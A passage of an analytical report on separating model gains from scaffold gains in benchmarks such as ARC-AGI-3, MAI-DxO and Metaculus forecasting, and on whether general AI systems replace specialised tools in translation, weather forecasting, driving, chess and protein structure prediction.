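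A much larger difference of this kind appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out, and people can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models from different companies on one standard scaffold. On that scaffold, the best score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second scaffold, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what a model retains during a long session.

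These scores are not enough to determine how much of the 99.4-point rise is due to the better models and how much to the second scaffold. The models added 62.2 points on the standard scaffold, and the second scaffold then added 37.2 for Astra. Counting the scaffold's gain first could give a different split, but it would require a score for Claude Opus 4.6 on the second scaffold. That score may be impossible to get, because OpenAI designed the features for its own models. The invented scores below show how much the split depends on it.

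| Claude Opus 4.6 on the second scaffold (invented) | Points from the scaffold, counted first | Points from the better model, counted second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 99.4 |
| 30% | 29.5 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 39.9 |

If the first row were true, the second scaffold would be useless to a weak model and very valuable to a strong one, so much of the gain would come from using the strong model and the scaffold together rather than from either alone.

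The percentage scale also limits how much the second scaffold could add, because Astra had only 37.3 points left to gain. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the scaffold added slightly more than the better models did (6.4 units against 5.8). But log-odds are very sensitive to small changes near 100%. If Astra had scored 99% with the scaffold instead of 99.9%, the scaffold's gain would have been only 4.1 units.

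It is safe to conclude that models improved enormously in under six months with the same scaffold, and that the best of them still did better with a different one. Even the labels "model" and "scaffold" are uncertain here, because OpenAI had a role in both, and a company can train a model to work with its own memory features and then sell the two together.

### MAI-DxO and the same models alone

In medical diagnosis, the missing kind of score is available. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a scaffold that emulates a panel of physicians with different approaches. One language model plays every physician. It keeps a list of likely diagnoses, chooses tests, argues against the leading diagnosis, tracks the cost and checks for mistakes. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis.

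Microsoft's researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short description of the patient, and a second program releases further findings only when the system asks a question or orders a test. Each test has a price, so the researchers can compare spending as well as accuracy.

The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly and spent 70% less on tests than o3 did alone. But o3 alone was right in about 79% of cases, so MAI-DxO hardly improved accuracy in this setting. A more expensive setting raised accuracy to 85.5%. Weaker models gained more than o3 did. McKay reports in *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* that the average improvement across all the models in the study was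 11 points.

A peer-reviewed study followed in *Science* in October 2026. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives results for a weaker and a stronger model.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Gain from MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% | about 22 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 points |
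| Gain from using GPT-5 | 32.5 points | about 14 points | |

Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5 raised the score by 32.5 points without the scaffold and by about 14 with it. A single figure for the model's contribution would therefore be misleading, because the contribution depends on whether the model is upgraded before or after the scaffold is added. GPT-5 alone did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with the whole panel, but it still benefited somewhat from the scaffold.

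GPT-5 had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain its smaller gain. Even in log-odds, MAI-DxO improved Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 0.9 and GPT-5 by about 0.3. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend. Webtekno's *Microsoft’un Yapay Zekâsı, Doktorları Geride Bıraktı!* reports that the researchers began with GPT-4.1 and found that better models did not eliminate the panel's advantage, though it could still shrink as models improve. The study also left out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on which the panel might add even less.

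The saving may matter more than the four points. GPT-5 alone ordered tests costing an estimated $8,400 per case, and MAI-DxO reduced this by about $3,000. But GPT-5 had only a short, basic prompt, and telling it to spend carefully might have saved some of that money without a panel. The estimates also leave out the extra computing that a panel needs. A fairer trial would give the single model the same advice about costs and the same computing budget, for instance by letting it attempt each case several times and choose among its answers.

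On a second set of cases, from an emergency department, MAI-DxO did not significantly improve on the model alone in either accuracy or cost. The panel may be useful mainly for rare and confusing illnesses, where arguing against the first plausible diagnosis helps.

### The doctors in the comparison

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The size of this lead depends heavily on what resources the doctors could use.

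| Cases | Help available to the doctors | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 preprint | none | 20% | 80% to 85.5% |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | none | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | reference materials | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency cases, 2026 study | reference materials | 47% | 80% |

The 21 doctors in the 2025 study worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, according to Medical Economics. Doctors in hospitals don't work under those conditions. In the later study, doctors who could look things up scored 14 points higher than those who could not. If the two groups were otherwise similar, being able to look things up helped the doctors more than three times as much as the panel helped GPT-5, so the argument about scaffolds applies to people too.

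Even the better-equipped doctors were general practitioners and internists working alone. Cases this difficult normally go to specialists or teams, and UA.News points out that the comparison included neither. The result is strong evidence that the system beats generalists at these written exercises, but it does not show that the system is superhuman at diagnosis in the strict sense.

Most of the lead in accuracy comes from the model. GPT-5 alone was about 43 points more accurate than the doctors with reference materials on the journal cases, and MAI-DxO added only about four more. The system's tests also cost less than those the doctors chose. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports Microsoft's estimate that they cost between a third and a half as much. The saving in the 2025 preprint was only 20%, so this advantage seems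 to depend on the setting and on which doctors take part.

The exercise also differs from treating a patient. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, if a case file didn't answer a question, the program that supplied the findings could generate an answer. The emergency cases came from 488 hospital records. The researchers used 325 for the published results and 163 for development. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the other records had errors at the same rate and nobody fixed them, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%, just above the system's 80%. The true error rate could be lower if the reviewers had chosen doubtful records.

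Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who agree will talk to the system alongside their normal treatment. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If the trial also recorded what the underlying model would have recommended alone, it could show whether the panel helps outside the simulation.

### Forecasting bots with a plain prompt

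Unlike the other comparisons, the forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus cover several model generations. Metaculus enters simple bots, which give a language model a summary of the news and a single prompt. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how events might lead to a "yes" or a "no", then reminds it that the world usually changes slowly and asks for a probability. Metaculus has made only minor changes to the prompt since 2024, so a newer bot differs from an older one mainly in its model.

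| Tournament | Metaculus bot | Place among all bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th |
| October–December 2024 | o1-preview | 6th |
| January–March 2025 | o1 | 1st |
| April–June 2025 | o3 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | a research service from AskNews | 10th |
| January–April 2026 | GPT-5.1 | outside the top ten |

The simple bots ranked well until mid-2025 and then fell. In spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 bot was the only one of Metaculus's own entries in the top 20, and it placed behind bots that ran several kinds of research or pooled several models. If models needed forecasting scaffolds less as they improved, the simple bots should have risen in the ranking or at least kept their place.

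However, a bot's ranking also depends on its competitors. Start-ups with more money and staff than a hobbyist have entered the tournaments, and they may have made their bots much better without the scaffold becoming more important in general. Even the simple bots rely on more than the model, because the news summaries are a form of retrieval, so a test of the model alone would have to remove those too.

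Improving the prompt can help as much as using a newer model. When Metaculus ranked its own bots against each other, GPT-4.1 with an improved prompt averaged 6.84 points. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning averaged 6.47 with the standard prompt, and Grok 4 averaged 6.17. GPT-4.1 performed about as well as these much newer models, though the confidence intervals overlap too widely to show that it was better.

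Metaculus concluded from its survey of developers that scaffold choices matter more when everyone uses the best models. This could be true even if scaffolds add no more points than before, because when all the entrants use equally good models, the remaining differences between their bots have to come from something else.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Specialised systems can keep this lead even if ordinary models eventually catch up with each one. Suppose models improve by one point a month and a good scaffold adds six points to any of them. An ordinary model will match today's best specialised system in six months, but by then someone can put the scaffold around the new model and be six points ahead again. The lead disappears only if the scaffold adds less to each successive model, as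 may be happening with MAI-DxO.

### What later models absorb

Scaffolds often provide gains that later models can achieve without them, but some components stay useful because training cannot supply what they provide. Medprompt, a Microsoft scaffold for answering medical exam questions with GPT-4, had both kinds of component. Zaharia and colleagues explain that it looked up similar questions, used them as examples with worked reasoning, then generated and judged up to 11 solutions. It outperformed models specialised for medicine.

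*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori et al., 2024) later tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With a plain prompt, it scored 96% on a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, compared with about 90% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding example questions to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score. Pooling several of its answers could still help, but at a higher cost.

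Instructions on how to think are the part of a scaffold that training can most easily replace. Once developers have trained a model to reason in steps and question its first idea, instructions to do so add little. Much of MAI-DxO consists of such instructions, so its gain in accuracy will probably keep shrinking. Its saving on tests may last longer, because the hospital decides how much to spend on a patient, and the model cannot infer that from the symptoms.

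Systems still use search and repeated attempts, but users no longer see them as a separate component. Deep Think explored several solutions inside a product that users treat as one model, and reasoning models can try an approach, reject it and start again within a single answer. These methods still use extra computing, as one would expect from Sutton's essay.

Retrieval and access controls should last, because training can't supply this morning's news or guarantee that a confidential file stays private. Verifiers should last too, because a test suite or a proof checker works independently of the model. This supports Marcus's case for exact tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers, but gives less support to his case for hand-written rules about a subject, which Sutton expects to fail.

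Routing tasks between models will remain worthwhile as long as their prices differ widely, but it makes it even harder to tell how much each model contributes to a result. In July 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that the company's small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, led Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the CyberGym benchmark at half the cost. *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026) notes that this result required MDASH, a system that coordinates several models and sends the hard tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models. Testing the small model without that help would show how much of the lead comes from the model itself.

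## Whether integrated systems are replacing single-purpose tools

When a broader system learns to do the job of a single-purpose tool, people may stop using the tool, developers may keep it as a component that the broader system calls, or people may keep using it on its own because it is cheaper, faster or more accurate.

Each outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that a new system has replaced an old tool requires usage figures over time that show the tool's work moving to the system. A description of how the larger system works is enough to show that a tool has become a component. Showing that a tool has survived requires evidence that people still use it, along with accuracy on the same test or cost per task to explain why. A benchmark score alone cannot show that anybody switched, since a company may keep a weaker tool because of a contract, a privacy rule or old software that depends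 on it.

Some integrated systems, such as MAI-DxO with its panel of simulated doctors, contain no single-purpose tools at all.

### Translation

Services such as Google Translate and DeepL built their business on networks trained only to translate. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares such systems with general-purpose language models on new texts. In 2025, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation for about half the language pairs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. Human translations made the top group in only six of 15 pairs, but the contest did not set out to recruit the best translators, so this does not show that machines outperform them.

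Dranch (2025), one of the co-authors, adds in the slides *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task. In that contest, a specialised system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, though people rated it considerably lower than the leaders.

WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for the following year's contest. The 2026 scores below come from automatic judges, so they are weaker evidence. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation model from the company Cohere and compares it with other systems that have under a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cohere ran the test itself, and the paper discloses that its lead author also helps to organise WMT.

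| System | Type | WMT26 texts, scored by a language model | Older WMT texts, scored by xCOMET | Following a glossary | Preserving web and data formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | general model retrained to translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | general model | 81.6 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 59.4 |
| DeepL NextGen | translation service | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 64.5 |
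| Gemma 4 31B | general model | 79.5 | 79.2 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Command A+ | general model | 76.5 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 73.7 |
| Google Translate | translation service | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

Google Translate is 13 points behind Qwen in the first column of scores and two points ahead in the second. The second column's scores come from xCOMET, a smaller network trained on people's ratings of translations, and they cover different texts, so either the scoring model or the texts could explain the reversal. DeepL has the best xCOMET score in the table. The general models have a clearer advantage in the last two columns, which cover translations that must use a customer's preferred product names or keep a web page working.

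Cohere's translation model is a specialist made from a general-purpose model. It shares its foundation with Command A+ but scores seven points higher on the WMT26 texts. In the most important part of its training, the developers had the model draft a translation, a second model mark the errors and a third repair them. They repeated the marking and repair until no major error remained, or for ten rounds at most, then trained the model to prefer the repaired version to its own draft. Translation still has specialist models, but developers now mostly build them by adapting a language model instead of training only on translated texts. Most entrants in 2025 already used language models.

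### What a specialist translator costs

*Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, compares the quality and computing cost of specialised and general models on the same tests. Its largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion. A standard approximation for the work a model does is

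operations ≈ 2 × parameters in use × number of tokens

The table applies this to a translation of a million tokens. The last row assumes that the model writes two tokens of reasoning for every token of translation. The scores are Tencent's, out of 100.

| Model | Operations | Average score | Average without the Chinese minority languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 88.5 | 90 |
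| Gemma 4 31B | 62 × 10¹⁵ | 75.9 | 84 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 186 × 10¹⁵ | 84.8 | 89 |

The specialist model uses about a tenth as much computing as the general model and scores almost 13 points higher. With reasoning, the general model closes most of that gap but, on this assumption, uses 31 times as much computing as the specialist. Tencent similarly says that its model outperforms some that need more than 30 times as much computing.

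More than half of the 13-point lead comes from one of the four test sets, which covers translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Few other companies have much reason to train for this. Without that set, Gemma with reasoning is only about a point behind. The scores are also rough, since Tencent's automatic judge picked the translation that experts preferred in just 60% of pairs, although individual human annotators averaged only 55%. One of the judge's two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the highest score of any translator when it used reasoning.

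The number of operations is also not the same as the price. A tenfold difference would matter to a company that translates every message on a social network, but hardly to one that translates a few documents a month. A customer who wants the best quality may still pay for a general model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92.1, about 3.6 points above Tencent's specialist, but OpenAI does not disclose the model's size, so the same calculation can't be done for it.

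### Small languages, small computers and combined systems

Specialized systems have a larger advantage in languages with little written text. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a family of translation models for 1,600 languages and compares them with the strongest rival on automatic tests. When the models translated from a widely used language into a rarer one, human judges gave them an average of 2.99 on a five-point scale and the rival 1.61. The models were clearly better than the rival, but their translations were still mediocre on average.

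Someone who has to translate on an ordinary computer, perhaps because the documents are confidential, may also do better with an older system built only for translation. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compared small general models with dedicated systems by counting the characters and words that each translation shared with a reference translation. The dedicated systems scored higher in every target language, although the difference in Spanish could easily have been chance. In Spanish, a dedicated model with 1.3 billion parameters matched a general one with 14 billion. Some of the gaps were smaller on a second measure that depends less on exact wording.

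Many of the newest systems join several components. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a series of translations, each refining the last. Other language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists teams of agents, a system that chooses a model for each language pair, and an entry built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. It also includes a paper on translating between Japanese and Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan. The system in that paper keeps a specialised translation network as a component, which informs a general-purpose model.

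*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the contest's entries with an automatic judge and put Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT 5.5 near the top. Wayfinder combines several models and checks their output, Lumen is a specialised translation model, and GPT 5.5 is a general-purpose one, so all three approaches can do well. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked first, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. This may be because the judge doesn't penalise translations that stay close to the source text's structure.

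There is much less data on use. OpenAI's 2025 analysis of ChatGPT conversations classed about 4.5% of messages as requests for translation. ChatGPT handles billions of messages a day, so that is a lot of translation, but the figure does not show how many of those users would otherwise have opened Google Translate or translated nothing. The two kinds of product are also merging. In December 2025 Google began using Gemini for some text translation inside Google Translate, so people can keep using the same single-purpose product after Google has changed the engine behind it. Measuring replacement would require knowing how many words each engine translates, and the companies do not publish comparable figures.

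### Weather forecasting

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe, has run such a model for decades. In February 2025 it added a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), to its daily operations. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds that prediction back in, taking forty steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

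ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than the physical model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. It also reported that making a forecast with AIFS takes about a thousand times less energy. That figure leaves out the energy used to train the model and to prepare the data each forecast starts from.

The physical model can still show hills, coasts and small storms in more detail, because its cells are about 9 kilometres across, compared with roughly 30 for AIFS in 2025. It also seems more reliable in record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physical model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than several leading learned models, which tended to underestimate the extremes. The physical model's equations still apply to such events, but a learned model has no examples of them to learn from.

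Learned models can also blur a forecast. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, and each is equally likely to be hit. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 20 millimetres for both, although neither town will get that amount. In July 2025 ECMWF added a version of AIFS that produces a set of different forecasts and is trained to give them a realistic spread. It can put the storm over one town in half of its forecasts and over the other in the rest.

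AIFS also depends on the physical model. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so ECMWF fills them by combining the observations with a short physical forecast, and AIFS starts from the result. Its historical training data came from a similar process. Without the physical model, ECMWF would need another way to prepare the starting conditions. Researchers have built experimental systems that predict directly from observations, so this dependence may not last.

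ECMWF's daily operations show directly which tools are in use, so they are better evidence than any accuracy score. They show that a single-purpose tool has become part of a larger system and also still runs on its own. They do not show how much weight forecasters in each country give to the two models when the models disagree.

### Driving

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without a person at the wheel. Its software has one job but many parts:

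1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, observe the road, and a network combines their signals into one picture of the surroundings.
2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, helps to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle.
3. Another network predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.
4. A separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it.
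5. If the situation is still unclear, the car can ask a remote worker a question, such as which lane is open. The worker gives information or suggests a path, and the software keeps control of the driving.

Remote help can become a bottleneck. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many self-driving cars sent requests for confirmation at once, and some stopped in the road while they waited.

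The AI Index reported that Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week. The latest official data cover only California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service, so the national total is probably well above 450,000 now. Four million trips a month would be about 930,000 a week, with more than 60% of them outside California, but the four million figure is hard to check because Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. The service is still growing, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports an expansion within a single week in October.

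Waymo's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. There are several objections to the comparison:

- Waymo made it. Outsiders can examine the crash reports that companies must file with the US government, but they depend on Waymo for much of the mileage data.
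- Nobody reports every minor human crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones. Serious crashes are a safer comparison, but they are so rare that the estimate is imprecise.
- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be a harder opponent.
- By Hubbard's account, nearly half the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo would therefore have somewhat fewer injuries per mile even if it crashed just as often.

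The last objection does not apply to pedestrians, and it could hardly explain an 85% reduction by itself. The evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the average driver is strong, but it does not compare Waymo with the best drivers.

Comparing death rates takes far more data. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its fatality rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. The US rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A single fatal crash would increase the distance needed. A low crash rate can also hide a particular fault. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

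Waymo takes over work previously done by people rather than by another tool. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This suggests that passengers are using Waymo in place of human drivers, although lower demand for rides or competition from other drivers could also have contributed. Waymo's cars still use specialised components, now alongside knowledge from a general-purpose model.

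### Chess

Stockfish adopted a new technique but still only plays chess. Until 2020, it scored positions with rules that programmers had written and tuned by hand. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, which made the engine stronger by roughly 80 to 100 rating points. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written scoring rules.

The network had to be very fast, because Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. Its first layer adds up a list of numbers for each piece, depending on where that piece and the king stand. An ordinary move changes the place of only one piece, so the engine can update the total instead of calculating it again:

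new total = old total − numbers for the old square + numbers for the new square

With 30 pieces on the board, this takes two steps instead of 30. A capture needs one more subtraction, and after a king move the engine has to recalculate part of the total. The later layers are small enough to run in full each time.

The developers have also trained Stockfish's networks on positions from Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish therefore benefits from Leela's evaluations without running Leela's larger, slower network during a game. Even with these additions, Stockfish is still a single-purpose tool for playing chess.

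People still use the chess engine Stockfish. Lichess, a free chess site, runs it to analyse users' games, and many other chess programs use it in the same way. A general-purpose model can also call Stockfish to find a sound move, which takes far less computation than working the move out in words. Because Stockfish is both faster and more accurate at this task, there is little reason to replace it.

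### Protein structure

AlphaFold 2's victory in 2020 made specialised networks the usual way to predict a protein's shape, and they still are. A public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions, and Google DeepMind said in late 2025 that over three million researchers had used AlphaFold. The user count is good evidence of wide use, but it is cumulative, so it doesn't show whether use is now rising or falling.

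AlphaFold's competitors are mostly other single-purpose tools. In the 2024 round of the CASP contest, many of the leading groups built on AlphaFold by improving the search for related proteins or generating many more candidate shapes. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins bound to DNA or to small molecules such as drugs, and open programs such as Boltz and Chai do similar work. ESMFold, from Meta, skips the search for related proteins. This makes it much faster but usually less accurate, so it suits screening millions of sequences.

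Researchers also use AlphaFold as a component when they design new proteins. In one common procedure, the program RFdiffusion proposes a shape, and ProteinMPNN chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. AlphaFold then predicts the chain's shape, and the researchers discard designs whose predicted shape differs from the proposed one. AlphaFold is an imperfect verifier, so the researchers still make and test the surviving designs in a laboratory.

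A language model can read papers about a protein, then write and run code that uses AlphaFold. This makes AlphaFold easier to use but does not replace it. There is no public count of how many AlphaFold predictions scientists request directly and how many come from such automated systems.

### Which outcome is commonest

On this evidence, developers most often keep the single-purpose tool as a component of a larger system. ECMWF's physical model prepares the data for AIFS, chess sites call Stockfish, protein designers check their work with AlphaFold, and Waymo's cars depend on parts built for driving. Three of these tools are also still used on their own, so a tool often serves both as a component and independently. The evidence for outright replacement is weakest. Translation comes closest, but the documented change there is mainly in how developers build translators.

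However, these cases are biased towards tools that survived, because each involves a large organisation or an active community that still maintains and measures its tool. A small company that replaces its complaint-sorting program with a language model has no reason to announce it. Replacement may be much more common in office work of that kind, where a modest loss of accuracy matters less than having only one system to maintain.

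Better data would have to come from the companies that handle the requests. A translation service could publish how many words each type of engine translates, and a cloud provider could report how often customers' agents call specialised models. Researchers could also ask businesses every year which tools they have stopped paying for and what they use instead. Without such figures, a fall in the use of single-purpose tools could go unnoticed for some time.
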